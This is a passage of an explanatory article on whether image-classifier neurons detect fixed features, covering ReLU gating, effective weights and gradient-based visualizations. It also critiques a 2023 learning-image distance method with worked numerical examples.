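# Do neurons in image classifiers detect fixed features or follow the input? Evidence from convolutional and fully connected layers

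## What it means for a neuron to detect a fixed feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a score for each class on a list, such as cat, dog or truck. The class with the highest score is the program's answer. Since about 2012, most image classifiers have been artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Training on labelled pictures sets the numbers inside each neuron. No programmer decides what a neuron is for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. A basic question is whether a neuron responds to the same thing in every picture or to something different in each.

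Most research on this question deals with convolutional networks. According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), these networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers, a different design, have taken over since 2021.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour picture stores three numbers at each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. A neuron takes some of these numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and outputs a single number. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum, called the pre-activation, is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. It is large when the inputs are high where the weights are high,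 so the weights work as a kind of template, and the sum measures how well the input fits it.

The neuron then applies an activation function to the sum. These networks usually use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns all others into zero. The neuron above therefore outputs 0.666. A neighbouring neuron in the same example has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, and its sum is about −3.02, so it outputs 0. We can think of the ReLU as a gate that is on for the first neuron and off for its neighbour, though a different input could reverse that. The gates matter because without them a stack of layers would amount to one big weighted sum of the pixels.

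The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer has one neuron per class. Different kinds of layer differ in which inputs each neuron gets.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the layer below and has its own weight for each. Ten such neurons connected to the picture's 3,072 numbers need 30,720 weights. If the first layer is fully connected, each of its neurons has a template as large as the entire picture. The layer treats the picture as one long list that doesn't record which pixels are neighbours.

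A convolutional layer preserves the picture's grid layout. Its weights are grouped into small sets called filters. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels and three colours has 75 weights and one bias. The network slides the filter across the picture and computes a weighted sum of the 75 numbers beneath it at each position. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down on a 32-by-32 picture, so it produces a grid of 784 outputs, called its feature map. Each entry in that map is one neuron, and all 784 neurons use the same 76 numbers, which is called weight sharing. Six filters therefore give 4,704 neurons with 456 trainable numbers, while a fully connected layer with as many neurons would need more than 14 million.

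Each of those neurons depends on only a small patch of the picture, its receptive field. In the first convolutional layer, the patch is as wide as the filter. A neuron in the next layer combines neighboring first-layer outputs, each of which depends on its own patch, so its receptive field is wider. For filters of width K, Li and colleagues give the receptive field's width after L layers as 1 + L(K − 1). With K = 3, a network would need sixteen layers before one neuron could depend on the full width of a 32-pixel picture.

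Pooling layers shrink the grid, so it takes fewer layers for a neuron to cover a large part of the picture. Max pooling, the usual kind, divides a feature map into two-by-two blocks and keeps the largest number in each. A block holding 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes 6. Pooling has no weights to train, but which of the four positions it keeps depends on the picture. As with the ReLU gates, this means the route from pixels to a later neuron can change while every weight stays the same.

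The two main kinds of layer, convolutional and fully connected, do the same arithmetic. Course notes from UC Berkeley (2019) describe a convolutional layer as a fully connected one in which all weights outside the receptive field are zero and the remaining ones are shared. In the notes' small example, this reduces the number of weights from 1,225 to 9. A method that works on fully connected layers can therefore run on convolutional ones with little change.

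Training gives early filters recognisable patterns. The first layer of AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, has 64 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, and many of them show edges at some angle or pairs of opposing colours. Li and colleagues call such filters "local image templates" and contrast them with the "whole-image templates" of a fully connected network. Filters in deeper convolutional layers are harder to show as images and tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters.

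### The claim, and what hangs on it

Dou, Shen and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Understanding neural network through neuron level visualization* that neurons in early convolutional layers tend to learn fixed local features, and that this tendency weakens in deeper convolutional layers. They wrote that neurons in fully connected layers "have no fixed learning features", meaning that what such a neuron detects changes with the image.

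They count each position of a feature map as one neuron. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" for a filter's whole feature map, while others call the map a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position.

The claim matters for understanding a network by labelling its neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how convenient an "ideal" classifier would be, in which each neuron fires (gives a clearly positive output) only in the presence of a specific visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* explains that someone who wants to know how a network distinguishes huskies from wolves could find the husky neuron and check whether it uses the outputs of neurons for snouts, fluffy fur and snow in the layer below. If the snow neuron contributes heavily, the network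 is relying on the background. But this only works if "snow" also describes what that neuron detects in pictures nobody has checked yet. If fully connected neurons have no fixed features, a label based on one photograph is little use for the next.

### Three questions inside one word

"Fixed" can mean at least three things here, and a neuron can be fixed in one sense and not in another.

Detecting a fixed feature can mean that a neuron's weights are constant. After training, the weights are always constant in both fully connected and convolutional layers, so the two kinds of layer can't differ in this sense. Convolutional layers also share weights across positions within an image, but that is separate from whether the weights stay the same from one image to the next.

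Detecting a fixed feature can also mean that, across all pictures, the neuron gives a higher output for one pattern than for others. Nobody can establish this from a single picture, and conclusions drawn from a large collection can still be wrong. *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose highest outputs all come from pictures of a dog with a tennis ball, which leaves unclear whether it responds to the dog, the ball, or both. Neuroscientists met the same problem much earlier. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, points out that a brain cell that seems to respond to faces might need the full arrangement of a face, or might respond to any two roughly aligned bars, such as eyebrows, or to a coloured oval. He adds that a cell could have separate peaks in its response for two or more quite different combinations of features.

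Finally, detecting a fixed feature can mean that the same pixels, or the same kind of pattern, drive the neuron on each picture where it fires. Whether this is true depends on both the neuron and the set of pictures.

A made-up dog neuron shows how a neuron can have a fixed preference while different parts of the image drive it. The neuron adds the outputs of an ear neuron and a snout neuron, subtracts 0.5, and applies a ReLU. In one photograph, a dog sleeps with its nose under a blanket, so the ear neuron gives 1, the snout neuron gives 0, and the dog neuron gives 0.5. In another, a dog pushes its snout through a fence with its ears out of view, so the inputs are 0 and 1 and the output is again 0.5. For a photograph of a teapot, both inputs are 0, the sum is −0.5, and the output is 0. The weights are the same in all three cases, and the neuron has one stable preference, dogs. But an ear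 drove it in the first photograph and a snout in the second, because the gates of the neurons below had switched. This changed the effective weights, which are the net influence of each pixel on the dog neuron.

If we replace the snout neuron with one that responds to car wheels and keep the arithmetic the same, the dog neuron becomes one that fires for dogs' ears and for cars. Its weights are still constant and the pattern that drives it still varies from picture to picture, but it no longer has a single preference that a label could describe. Because the driving pattern varies in both cases, that variation alone doesn't distinguish a dog neuron from one that responds to a mix of ears and wheels. The neurons of a first-layer filter for vertical edges are the simple case. They have constant weights and a single preferred pattern, and an edge drives them every time.

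Feucht and Bau describe a more extreme version of the dog neuron. Neuroscientists reported in 2005 that one cell in a human brain responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry dressed as Catwoman, to drawings of her, and to her written name, but not to other famous actors. A photograph and a line of text have next to nothing in common as pixels. (The finding remains contested, and one of its own authors has since expressed doubts about this line of work.)

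### Local, sparse and distributed codes

How a whole layer represents the contents of a picture is a separate question from what a single neuron detects. The classic definitions come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local representation gives each entity its own computing element, while a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many elements for each entity, so each element helps to represent many entities.

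This example uses four objects and four neurons, A to D, each either on (1) or off (0). Each cell below lists the states of A, B, C and D in that order.

| Object | Local code | Sparse code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1000 | 1000 | 1100 |
| Car | 0100 | 0100 | 0110 |
| Tree | 0010 | 0010 | 0011 |
| Cup | 0001 | 0011 | 1001 |
| Average share of neurons on | 1/4 | 5/16 | 1/2 |

In the local code, you can tell whether there is a dog from neuron A alone. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) compares this to a keyboard without a shift key, where each key stands for one character. The drawback is that N on-off neurons can represent at most N objects.

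In the distributed code, each object turns on two neurons and each neuron responds to two objects. If neuron A is on, the object is a dog or a cup, and you can only tell which from the other neurons. But distributed codes can represent far more objects, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns and N neurons have 2 to the power N.

A sparse code falls between these. Only a small share of the neurons is on for any one object, but a neuron may be on for more than one object, as C is here for trees and cups. Four neurons are too few to show this well. A hundred neurons with exactly five on at a time can form about 75 million patterns, while a local code with the same number of neurons can represent only a hundred objects. This kind of sparse code is still distributed because it uses the same neurons for different objects. Foldiak and Endres reserve the word "dense" for codes where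 about half the neurons are on.

If a picture contains a dog and a tree, adding their patterns gives 1010 in the local code, which can only mean a dog and a tree. In the distributed code, the sum is 1111, which could also mean a car and a cup. But overlapping patterns let a network generalize what it learns. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas are similar, the changes that store this fact also raise its estimate that gorillas like onions. A strictly local code needs an extra mechanism to generalize this way.

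Whether a code counts as local also depends on what one takes the "things" to be. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* borrows examples with coloured shapes from the neuroscience literature. In a simple version, the objects are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and the four neurons stand for red, blue, circle and square. Each object activates two neurons and each neuron responds to two objects, so the code is distributed for objects. It is local for colours, because one neuron stands only for red and another only for blue. Course slides from the University of Toronto define "distributed" as a many-to-many relationship between two types of representation, such as concepts and neurons, so the word has no definite meaning without a list of concepts.

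Foldiak and Endres also distinguish sparseness from selectivity. Sparseness describes how all the neurons respond to one object, which is shown in a single cell of the table above. Selectivity describes how one neuron responds to all the objects, which is shown by one digit followed down a column. Four neurons that all fire for dogs and nothing else would each be highly selective, but their response to a dog would not be sparse because all four would fire.

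The distinction between local and distributed codes does not correspond neatly to the senses of "fixed". The ear-or-snout neuron could serve as neuron A in the local code, because it fires for dogs and only for dogs, even though what drives it varies from photograph to photograph. Neuron A in the distributed code could respond to one shape that dogs and cups share, such as a curved outline, and respond to it the same way every time.

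## What the distance comparison can and cannot show

For a given input, Dou and colleagues drew a picture of each neuron, called its learning image, and measured the picture's distance from the input and from unrelated samples, which are other images from the same dataset. If the unrelated samples were much farther away than the input, they concluded that the neuron follows the input, and if the two distances were about equal, that it had learned a fixed feature. Whether either conclusion follows depends on what a learning image is, and their equations allow a simpler description of it than the one they give.

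### What a learning image is

The method first splits the input into pictures that each keep one pixel at its original value and have zeros everywhere else. A digit from MNIST, the set of handwritten digits used for the comparison, has 784 grey pixels and so gives 784 pictures. The learning image of a first-layer neuron is the sum of these pictures, each multiplied by the neuron's weight for that pixel. No two pictures keep the same pixel, so each value in the sum is the original pixel value times its weight. If the neuron is off, its learning image is blank instead.

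For a neuron in a later layer, the method takes the weighted sum of the learning images from the layer below, where neurons that are off contribute nothing. Each pixel in those images is the original pixel value multiplied by some number, so the same is true of each pixel in the sum. The multiplier in the sum is the pixel's effective weight. We can calculate it by adding the contributions of every route from the pixel to the neuron. A route contributes the product of its weights if all its gates are on, and zero otherwise.

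If x is the input and v(x) is the full set of effective weights, the learning image a is

a = v(x) ⊙ x

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For a third-layer neuron with weights w,

v(x) = W₁ᵀ G₁(x) W₂ᵀ G₂(x) w

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of the first two layers, the raised T swaps rows and columns, and G₁ and G₂ hold a one for each gate that is on and a zero for each that is off. Only the gates depend on the picture. Max pooling fits the same formula, because it passes on the learning image of whichever position it keeps.

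The neuron's pre-activation is v(x)·x + b(x), where the dot means multiplying pixel by pixel and adding up the results, and b(x) collects the biases that reach the neuron through open gates. The pixels of the learning image therefore add up to the pre-activation minus its bias terms. (Dou and colleagues' equations contain no biases.)

If we change one pixel slightly without flipping a gate, the pre-activation changes by the pixel's effective weight times the change. So v(x) is the gradient of the pre-activation with respect to the pixels, and the learning image is gradient times input. Dou and colleagues don't say this, but it follows from their equations. Gradient times input was already a common way to explain a network's predictions, and Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) include it among the standard methods they test in *B-cos Networks*.

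*Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026), a paper mainly about consciousness, uses the same identity and credits it to Srinivas and Fleuret (2019). In a ReLU network without biases, each output equals the dot product of its gradient and the input. The identity fails for sigmoid neurons, whose outputs level off near 0 and 1. A sigmoid neuron can have an output close to 1 and a gradient close to zero, so multiplying the gradient by the input would give a nearly blank image even though the neuron is strongly active.

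### How a gate changes the effective weights

A network with two pixels and three neurons is enough to show this. Neuron A has weights 1 and 1, so it adds the two pixels. Neuron B has weights −1 and 2. Neuron C is in the next layer and adds the outputs of A and B. None has a bias.

| Picture | Output of A | Output of B | Effective weights of C | Output of C | Learning image of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
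| 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0, 3 | 1.2 | 0, 1.2 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 (off) | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 (off) | 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.1 |

For the first picture, A and B are both on. The first pixel reaches C through A with weight 1 and through B with weight −1, so its effective weight is 0. The second pixel's effective weight is 1 + 2 = 3. For the second picture, B's weighted sum is −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so B is off and only the routes through A remain. The effective weights are now 1 and 1, although the network's own weights have not changed.

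B's gate flips where the second pixel is half as bright as the first. All pictures on one side of that line give C the same effective weights. Rácz and Daróczy (2021), in *Gradient representations in ReLU networks as similarity functions*, call the full list of on and off states an activation pattern, and the set of inputs that share it an activation region. Within one activation region, the network is a single weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A linear region is a set of inputs over which the weights and constant stay the same, so it can cover several activation regions if the gates that separate them don't affect the output.

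The number of linear regions in a deep network can grow exponentially with depth, as Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues point out in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). But we can't infer from this how much the effective weights differ between two ordinary photographs. In the toy network, closing B's gate removes one of the two terms in C's effective weights. In a layer with 250 neurons on, closing one gate removes one of 250 terms, and the new effective weights may be hard to distinguish from the old ones.

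The last two rows of the table matter more for the 2023 comparison. Both pictures give C the same effective weights, but its learning images differ because each one is identical to its input. Each learning image's distance from its input is therefore zero. By the distance measure, C would follow the input perfectly, even though it only adds up the pixels in each of these two pictures.

### Constant weights with opposite verdicts

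A neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network has 784 weights and no gates below it, so v(x) is simply its trained weights, the same for every picture. Its learning image is this fixed mask applied to each picture.

MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background, and black pixels have the value zero if they keep their usual scale. The learning image is therefore zero outside the strokes, whatever the weights are, and nonzero on the strokes except where a weight is exactly zero, which almost never happens. So the outline of the digit appears in the learning image of almost any fully connected neuron that is on.

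Dou and colleagues saw outlines of the input in the learning images of every layer of their fully connected network. For the correct-class output neuron, the share of the input's active pixels that remained active in the learning image was 1.0 at each of three levels of accuracy. They read this as evidence that the neurons learn global features. The formula predicts both results from the wiring alone, for almost any set of weights.

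The paper finds a large gap between the two distances in every layer of the fully connected network, including the first. If "no fixed learning features" means that a neuron applies different weights to different pictures, the claim is false for that first layer, because its effective weights are constant. The first convolutional layer also has constant effective weights, but the paper concludes that its features are fixed. Since the weights are constant in both layers, something else must have produced the difference in distances.

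### Why the gap depends on how much a neuron sees

Let x′ be an unrelated sample, and let |x| be the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared pixels. Reading the paper's distance as the ordinary Euclidean one, we can expand the two squared distances and subtract:

|a − x′|² − |a − x|² = |x′|² − |x|² + 2(a·x − a·x′)

For pictures of equal length, the first two terms on the right cancel, leaving 2(a·x − a·x′). Substituting a = v(x) ⊙ x turns this into a sum over pixels, where pixel i contributes 2 vᵢ xᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Pixels outside the neuron's receptive field have an effective weight of zero and contribute nothing, so a neuron with a small receptive field can only produce a small gap.

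A constructed example shows the size of this effect. Two black-and-white pictures each have 100 lit pixels (value 1), and 30 of these are lit in both. One neuron takes the whole picture as input and gives every pixel a weight of 0.5, so its learning image is a copy of the input at half brightness.

- Its squared distance to its own input is 100 × 0.5² = 25, so the distance is 5.0.
- Its squared distance to the unrelated picture is 95, so the distance is 9.7. The 100 half-bright pixels each differ from the unrelated picture by 0.5, which adds 25, and the 70 pixels that are lit only in the unrelated picture add 1 each.

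Another neuron also has a weight of 0.5 for every pixel it receives, but it receives only a 3 by 3 patch. All nine pixels are lit in its own input, and on average 30 per cent of them are lit in other pictures. Its learning image has nine half-bright pixels and is black elsewhere. This image is at a distance of √93.25, or about 9.7, from the neuron's own input and about 10.0 from an unrelated picture.

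Both neurons are fixed templates with the same constant weight. But under the 2023 interpretation, the neuron with the wide view follows its input (5.0 against 9.7), while the one with the narrow view detects a fixed feature (9.7 against 10.0).

We can also widen the patch step by step. The table keeps the weight at 0.5 and assumes that every pixel in the patch is lit in the neuron's own input, except in the last row, where that input is the whole picture.

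| Lit pixels the neuron sees | Distance to own input | Distance to unrelated picture | Gap in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 25 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| 49 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 34.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 70.0 |

The gap in squared distance is always 0.7 per lit pixel seen. Only the neuron's field of view changes from row to row, yet the distances go from "fixed" to "input-specific". Dou and colleagues report the same pattern for convolutional layers of increasing depth. Receptive fields widen with depth, and in their small convolutional network the share of the input's pixels that were active in the learning images also rose with depth. We would therefore expect their trend even if the neurons' weights did not depend on the input at all. We would also expect it if the weights became more input-dependent with depth, so the distances can't distinguish between these explanations.

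The size of the weights causes a similar problem. In a ReLU network, we can divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiply its outgoing weights by ten without changing the network's output for any picture. But the neuron's learning image becomes ten times fainter. If we do this to the neuron that sees the whole picture, its weight drops from 0.5 to 0.05, and its distances become 9.5 and 9.9. The comparison would now classify it as having a fixed feature instead of following the input.

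Real pictures also differ in length, so |x′|² − |x|² is generally not zero. In the example, an unrelated picture with seven fewer lit pixels outside the patch would be closer to the narrow neuron's learning image than that neuron's own input is. Averaging over many samples reduces this problem, but a thick digit like a bold 8 will still tend to be far from all other images.

There is also a reason to expect a positive gap for any active neuron. In a black-and-white picture, squaring a pixel doesn't change it, so a·x equals v(x)·x, which is the pre-activation minus the bias terms. Without biases, this is positive whenever the neuron is on. If the 30 shared pixels are an ordinary sample of the 100 lit ones, a·x′ will be about 30 per cent of a·x. The gap then averages 1.4 times the pre-activation, even for a neuron with random weights. (A large positive bias can break this, because it can switch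 on a neuron whose weights fit the picture badly.)

### How far away a blank picture is

In the constructed example, each photograph has 100 lit pixels, so an all-black picture is at a distance of exactly 10 from both. The narrow neuron's distances, 9.7 and 10.0, are close to 10 because its learning image is almost entirely black. Two distances can therefore be nearly equal simply because the learning image contains very little to compare.

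The same baseline can be estimated for MNIST. Dou and colleagues don't state the range of their pixel values, but networks usually receive MNIST pixels scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale, the squared pixel values of a digit add up to about 88 on average, so an all-black picture has a root-mean-square distance of about 9.4 from a digit. Dou and colleagues report distances of 8.35 to 9.10 between inputs and the learning images of the correct-class output neurons.

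The squared distance for the best of these learning images is about a fifth smaller than for a black image, and for the worst it is about 6 per cent smaller. These figures are rough because an average distance is always a little smaller than a root-mean-square one. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255, a black image would be about 2,400 away, so the reported values seem to fit a 0-to-1 scale better. But some programs shift and rescale the pixels before training, in which case zero no longer means black and the baseline would differ. The paper would need to state the scaling to settle this.

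The identity also explains why, for each digit, they found that the output neuron for the correct class had the learning image closest to the input. They concluded that this neuron "recovers the input sample better" than the others. The squared distance between an input x and a learning image a is |x|² − 2a·x + |a|². For nearly black-and-white digits, a·x is close to the neuron's score for its class, minus biases, so the neuron with the highest score tends to have the closest learning image unless that image is much brighter than the rest. In a network that classifies most digits correctly, the highest score usually belongs to the correct class, so the result largely reflects the network's accuracy. For the same reason, a more accurate network that gives higher scores to the correct digit would tend to have smaller distances, which they also found.

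For ReLU neurons without biases, the match between gradient and input holds for every set of weights, trained or random, so finding it in a trained network is no evidence about what the network learned. Balduzzi denies that the match is a tautology, since it breaks down for sigmoids, and he is right that it requires a particular kind of neuron. A large dot product also doesn't require the gradient to look like the picture. In the constructed example, the uniform weight of 0.5 has a dot product of 50 with both pictures, but as an image it is plain grey.

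### What would test the claim

The obvious remedy is to compare the effective weights themselves, without multiplying by x. For a given neuron, we would compute v(x) for many pictures and take the cosine similarity between pairs. This is 1 when two sets of weights have the same pattern and 0 when they are orthogonal. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, so rescaling a neuron doesn't affect it. The similarity is 1 for every first-layer neuron. For neuron C in the toy network, the weights (0, 3) and (1, 1) have a similarity of 0.71.

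A smaller repair would be to crop the pictures to each neuron's receptive field. With cosine similarity instead of distance, the narrow neuron in the constructed example would then score 1.0 against its own patch and about 0.55 against an unrelated one. The neuron whose receptive field covers the whole picture would score 1.0 and 0.30. Both would be classified as following the input, so they would no longer get opposite results. But both classifications would be wrong because the neurons' weights are constant, so cropping can't replace the comparison of effective weights. It can make the comparison between a convolutional and a fully connected layer fair, as could using a convolutional neuron deep enough that its receptive field covers the whole picture.

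To measure how much the gates matter for a neuron's output, we could also take the effective weights from one picture, apply them to another, and compare the result with the true pre-activation. In the toy network, the weights (0, 3) from the first picture give 0.6 on the second, where C's real output is 1.0. If weights from one picture predicted a neuron's response well across a whole dataset, we could reasonably call the neuron a fixed template even though its gates flip. Finally, repeating these measurements on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of any difference comes from the architecture.

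### How much effective weights vary with input and depth

Balduzzi and colleagues studied how the gradient of an untrained ReLU network, with random weights, changes from one input to another. In a plain network, where each layer feeds only the next, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers the gradient passes through. Two inputs are typical if, in every layer, each turns on half the neurons and a quarter of the neurons are on for both.

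The halving comes from the share of routes that are open for both inputs. With random weights, the products along different routes are unrelated, so only these shared routes make the two gradients alike. At each layer, half the neurons are on for a given input and a quarter are on for both, so each layer halves the fraction of one input's open routes that are also open for the other. That fraction is an eighth after three layers and about a thousandth after ten.

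For a fully connected network with two hidden layers, like the one in the 2023 study, the formula gives a correlation of 1 between the effective weights in the first layer, about 1/2 in the second, and about 1/4 for the output neurons. These values are probably too low for real digits, because similar pictures share more gates than the formula assumes. The assumption that a quarter of neurons are on for both inputs also depends on batch normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales each neuron's pre-activation. Without it, Balduzzi and colleagues found that this share rises with depth.

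They found the same tendency in convolutional networks. They built networks of 2 to 50 layers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured how closely the pixel gradients for a batch of photographs resembled unrelated noise. This resemblance increased quickly with depth in plain networks, but much more slowly in residual networks, whose skip connections carry a signal past some layers. For a residual network of 100 layers with batch normalisation and strongly scaled-down layers, their theory gives a typical correlation of 0.7, while the plain network's is practically zero.

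In an untrained network, the effective weights depend more on the input in deeper layers, and convolution doesn't prevent this. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as a network learns, but they leave open how training changes it.

For trained networks, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, looked at what the gates contribute. They write a network's output as a sum over routes and split each route's contribution in two. The "path feature" is the input pixel times the gates along the route, so it changes with the picture. The "path value" is the product of the weights, which is the same for all pictures. (Grouping the routes by the pixel they start from gives v(x).)

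They then trained networks in which one set of weights determines which gates are on and a separate set computes the output. In one version, they copied the gate-setting weights from a trained network, froze them, and trained the other set from scratch. In another, they froze random gate-setting weights instead. With Adam, a standard training method, the average test accuracies in per cent were as follows.

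| Network and data | Random gates | Gates from a trained network | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 96.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 72.4 |
| Convolutional with averaging layer, CIFAR-10 | 67.1 | 79.7 | 80.3 |

Gates copied from a trained network recover nearly all of the ordinary network's accuracy in these runs, and accuracy rises steadily the later in training the gates are copied. These results show that training shapes which gates open for which picture, and that this matters for classification. Lakshminarayanan and Singh go further and conclude that almost all the useful information is in the gates. This is a slight overstatement, because the network still has to learn a full set of weights, and random gates already reach 96 per cent on MNIST.

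So the dependence of v(x) on the picture is part of how these networks work, and it may be quite orderly. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cite Srivastava and colleagues (2014), who found that pictures of the same class switch on much more similar sets of neurons than pictures of different classes do. If so, a neuron's effective weights could be fairly stable from one handwritten 3 to the next and change more between a 3 and a 7. Comparing a learning image with unrelated samples pooled from all classes would not show this.

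Böhle and colleagues come closest to comparing effective weights directly, but in networks they designed for the purpose. An ordinary neuron's weighted sum equals the length of its weights times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos neuron sets the length of the weights to 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign. With B = 2, a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.25 times the length of the input, whereas an ordinary neuron with weights of length 1 would give 0.5 times that length. A B-cos neuron can respond strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the pictures.

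For each input, a B-cos network's output is also a single weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on that input. In the first layer, the weights keep the same pattern from picture to picture and change only in strength. Böhle and colleagues locate the evidence in a picture using the product of the weights and the input, which has the same form as a learning image. To show what a neuron responds to, they draw the weights instead. They hide pixels that don't contribute positively. The colours come from the weights, so a wheel in the drawing is not simply a copy of the wheel in the photograph.

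Böhle and colleagues drew the effective weights of neurons in layer 87 of a 121-layer network. Each neuron's weights change from photograph to photograph, but its drawings have a constant theme. One neuron's drawings show wheels, another's faces, and another's eyes. Böhle and colleagues checked the first 100 images for each of these neurons by hand and found that the drawings reliably showed the same concept. The neurons tolerate changes in colour, size and pose, and the researchers write that the neurons "do not just learn to align with simple, fixed patterns". In the terms used earlier, the neurons have a stable preference but no single driving pattern.

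This is good evidence that the combination exists, but it comes from selected neurons and the photographs that activate them most. It also doesn't directly apply to the networks in the 2023 study. On CIFAR-10, the weights matched patterns in the pictures better as B rose from 1 to 2.5. The drawings were least readable at B = 1, where the network is piecewise linear like a ReLU network. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to networks for graph data, notes that ReLU networks in general allow a similar rewriting, but that their weights at a given input usually lack this interpretation. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) brings the design to transformers, so input-dependent weights are not limited to convolutional and fully connected layers.

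None of these studies reports how similar v(x) is between pictures for trained neurons, layer by layer, in convolutional and fully connected networks with matched receptive fields. That measurement would settle the matter, and it would take little computation, since a standard deep-learning library can compute v(x) for one neuron and one picture in a single backward pass.

### What survives of the 2023 claim

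The claim that early convolutional neurons have fixed features is exactly true of the first convolutional layer, if it means that their effective weights are constant. There are no gates between those neurons and the pixels, so no experiment is needed. For the same reason, the claim is true of the first layer of a fully connected network, where Dou and colleagues concluded the opposite.

From the second layer up, effective weights depend on the gates below in both kinds of network. This includes the second convolutional layer, which the paper grouped with the first as having fixed features, and the fully connected layer in its convolutional network, which sits above three convolutional layers. Neurons in that fully connected layer apply the same weights to the features from the layer below for every digit, but their effective weights on the pixels change from one digit to the next. Whether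 such a neuron counts as a fixed detector depends on whether we describe its input as pixels or as features.

Mathematical analysis of untrained networks independently supports the idea that neurons in deeper layers depend more on the particular input. In that analysis, however, the effect comes from the number of gated layers and applies to fully connected networks as much as to convolutional ones. How strongly it holds after training is unknown for the networks in the 2023 study.

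## Pictures of a neuron made from one image, and tests on untrained networks

Dou and colleagues' learning images belong to a family of methods that was about ten years old in 2023. Each method runs one image through a trained network, picks a neuron, and sends a signal from that neuron back through the layers to the pixels. The resulting picture often looks like part of the image. We can test whether that likeness depends on training by running the same method on a network with random weights.

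### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose one neuron and set all other outputs in its layer to zero. Working back toward the input, the deconvnet undoes each layer's pooling, applies a ReLU to the result, and runs the layer's filters in reverse. Reversing the filters spreads each number back over the patch it came from, in proportion to the weights.

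Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, which is the set of effective weights v(x). Their maps show the size of each pixel's effective weight but not its sign. They also showed that a deconvnet does the same calculation as the gradient except at a ReLU. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two ReLU rules in guided backpropagation.

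At each ReLU, the method takes the signal R from the layer above and either passes it down or replaces it with zero. Let z be the neuron's pre-activation for the given image.

- The gradient passes R down if z is positive, so it uses the gates that the image set.
- The deconvnet passes R down if R itself is positive, whether or not the neuron was on.
- Guided backpropagation passes R down only if both z and R are positive.

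Here are the three rules for four neurons:

| Neuron | z | R | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose all four neurons receive the same pixel with a weight of 1. The gradient then gives the pixel −0.3, the deconvnet gives it 1.3 and guided backpropagation gives it 0.4. If we brighten the pixel by 0.1, the pre-activation of the neuron we are drawing falls by 0.03, as the gradient predicts. The other two methods give the pixel a positive number because they leave out neuron 2, through which the pixel lowers the response. Springenberg and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for the parts of an image that raise a neuron's activation. But as a result, only the gradient gives the neuron's effective weights.

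A learning image uses the gradient rule and then multiplies the result by the pixel values, so findings about the deconvnet and guided backpropagation don't automatically apply to it.

### How pooling carries the image's layout

When max pooling turns a block holding 1, 1, 5 and 6 into a 6, the output no longer shows where in the block the 6 was. A deconvnet needs that position to go backwards, so the position is recorded during the forward pass in what Zeiler and Fergus call a switch. On the way back, the deconvnet puts the signal where the 6 was and zeros in the other three places. The gradient does the same, because only the largest number affected the output.

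Two photographs can therefore give a neuron the same inputs and still produce different pictures of it, if their maxima were in different places. If we ignore the convolutions in between, three layers of two-by-two pooling place a signal at one of 64 positions in an 8-by-8 block, and the photograph determines which. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that a reconstruction resembles a small piece of the input because the switches are specific to that input.

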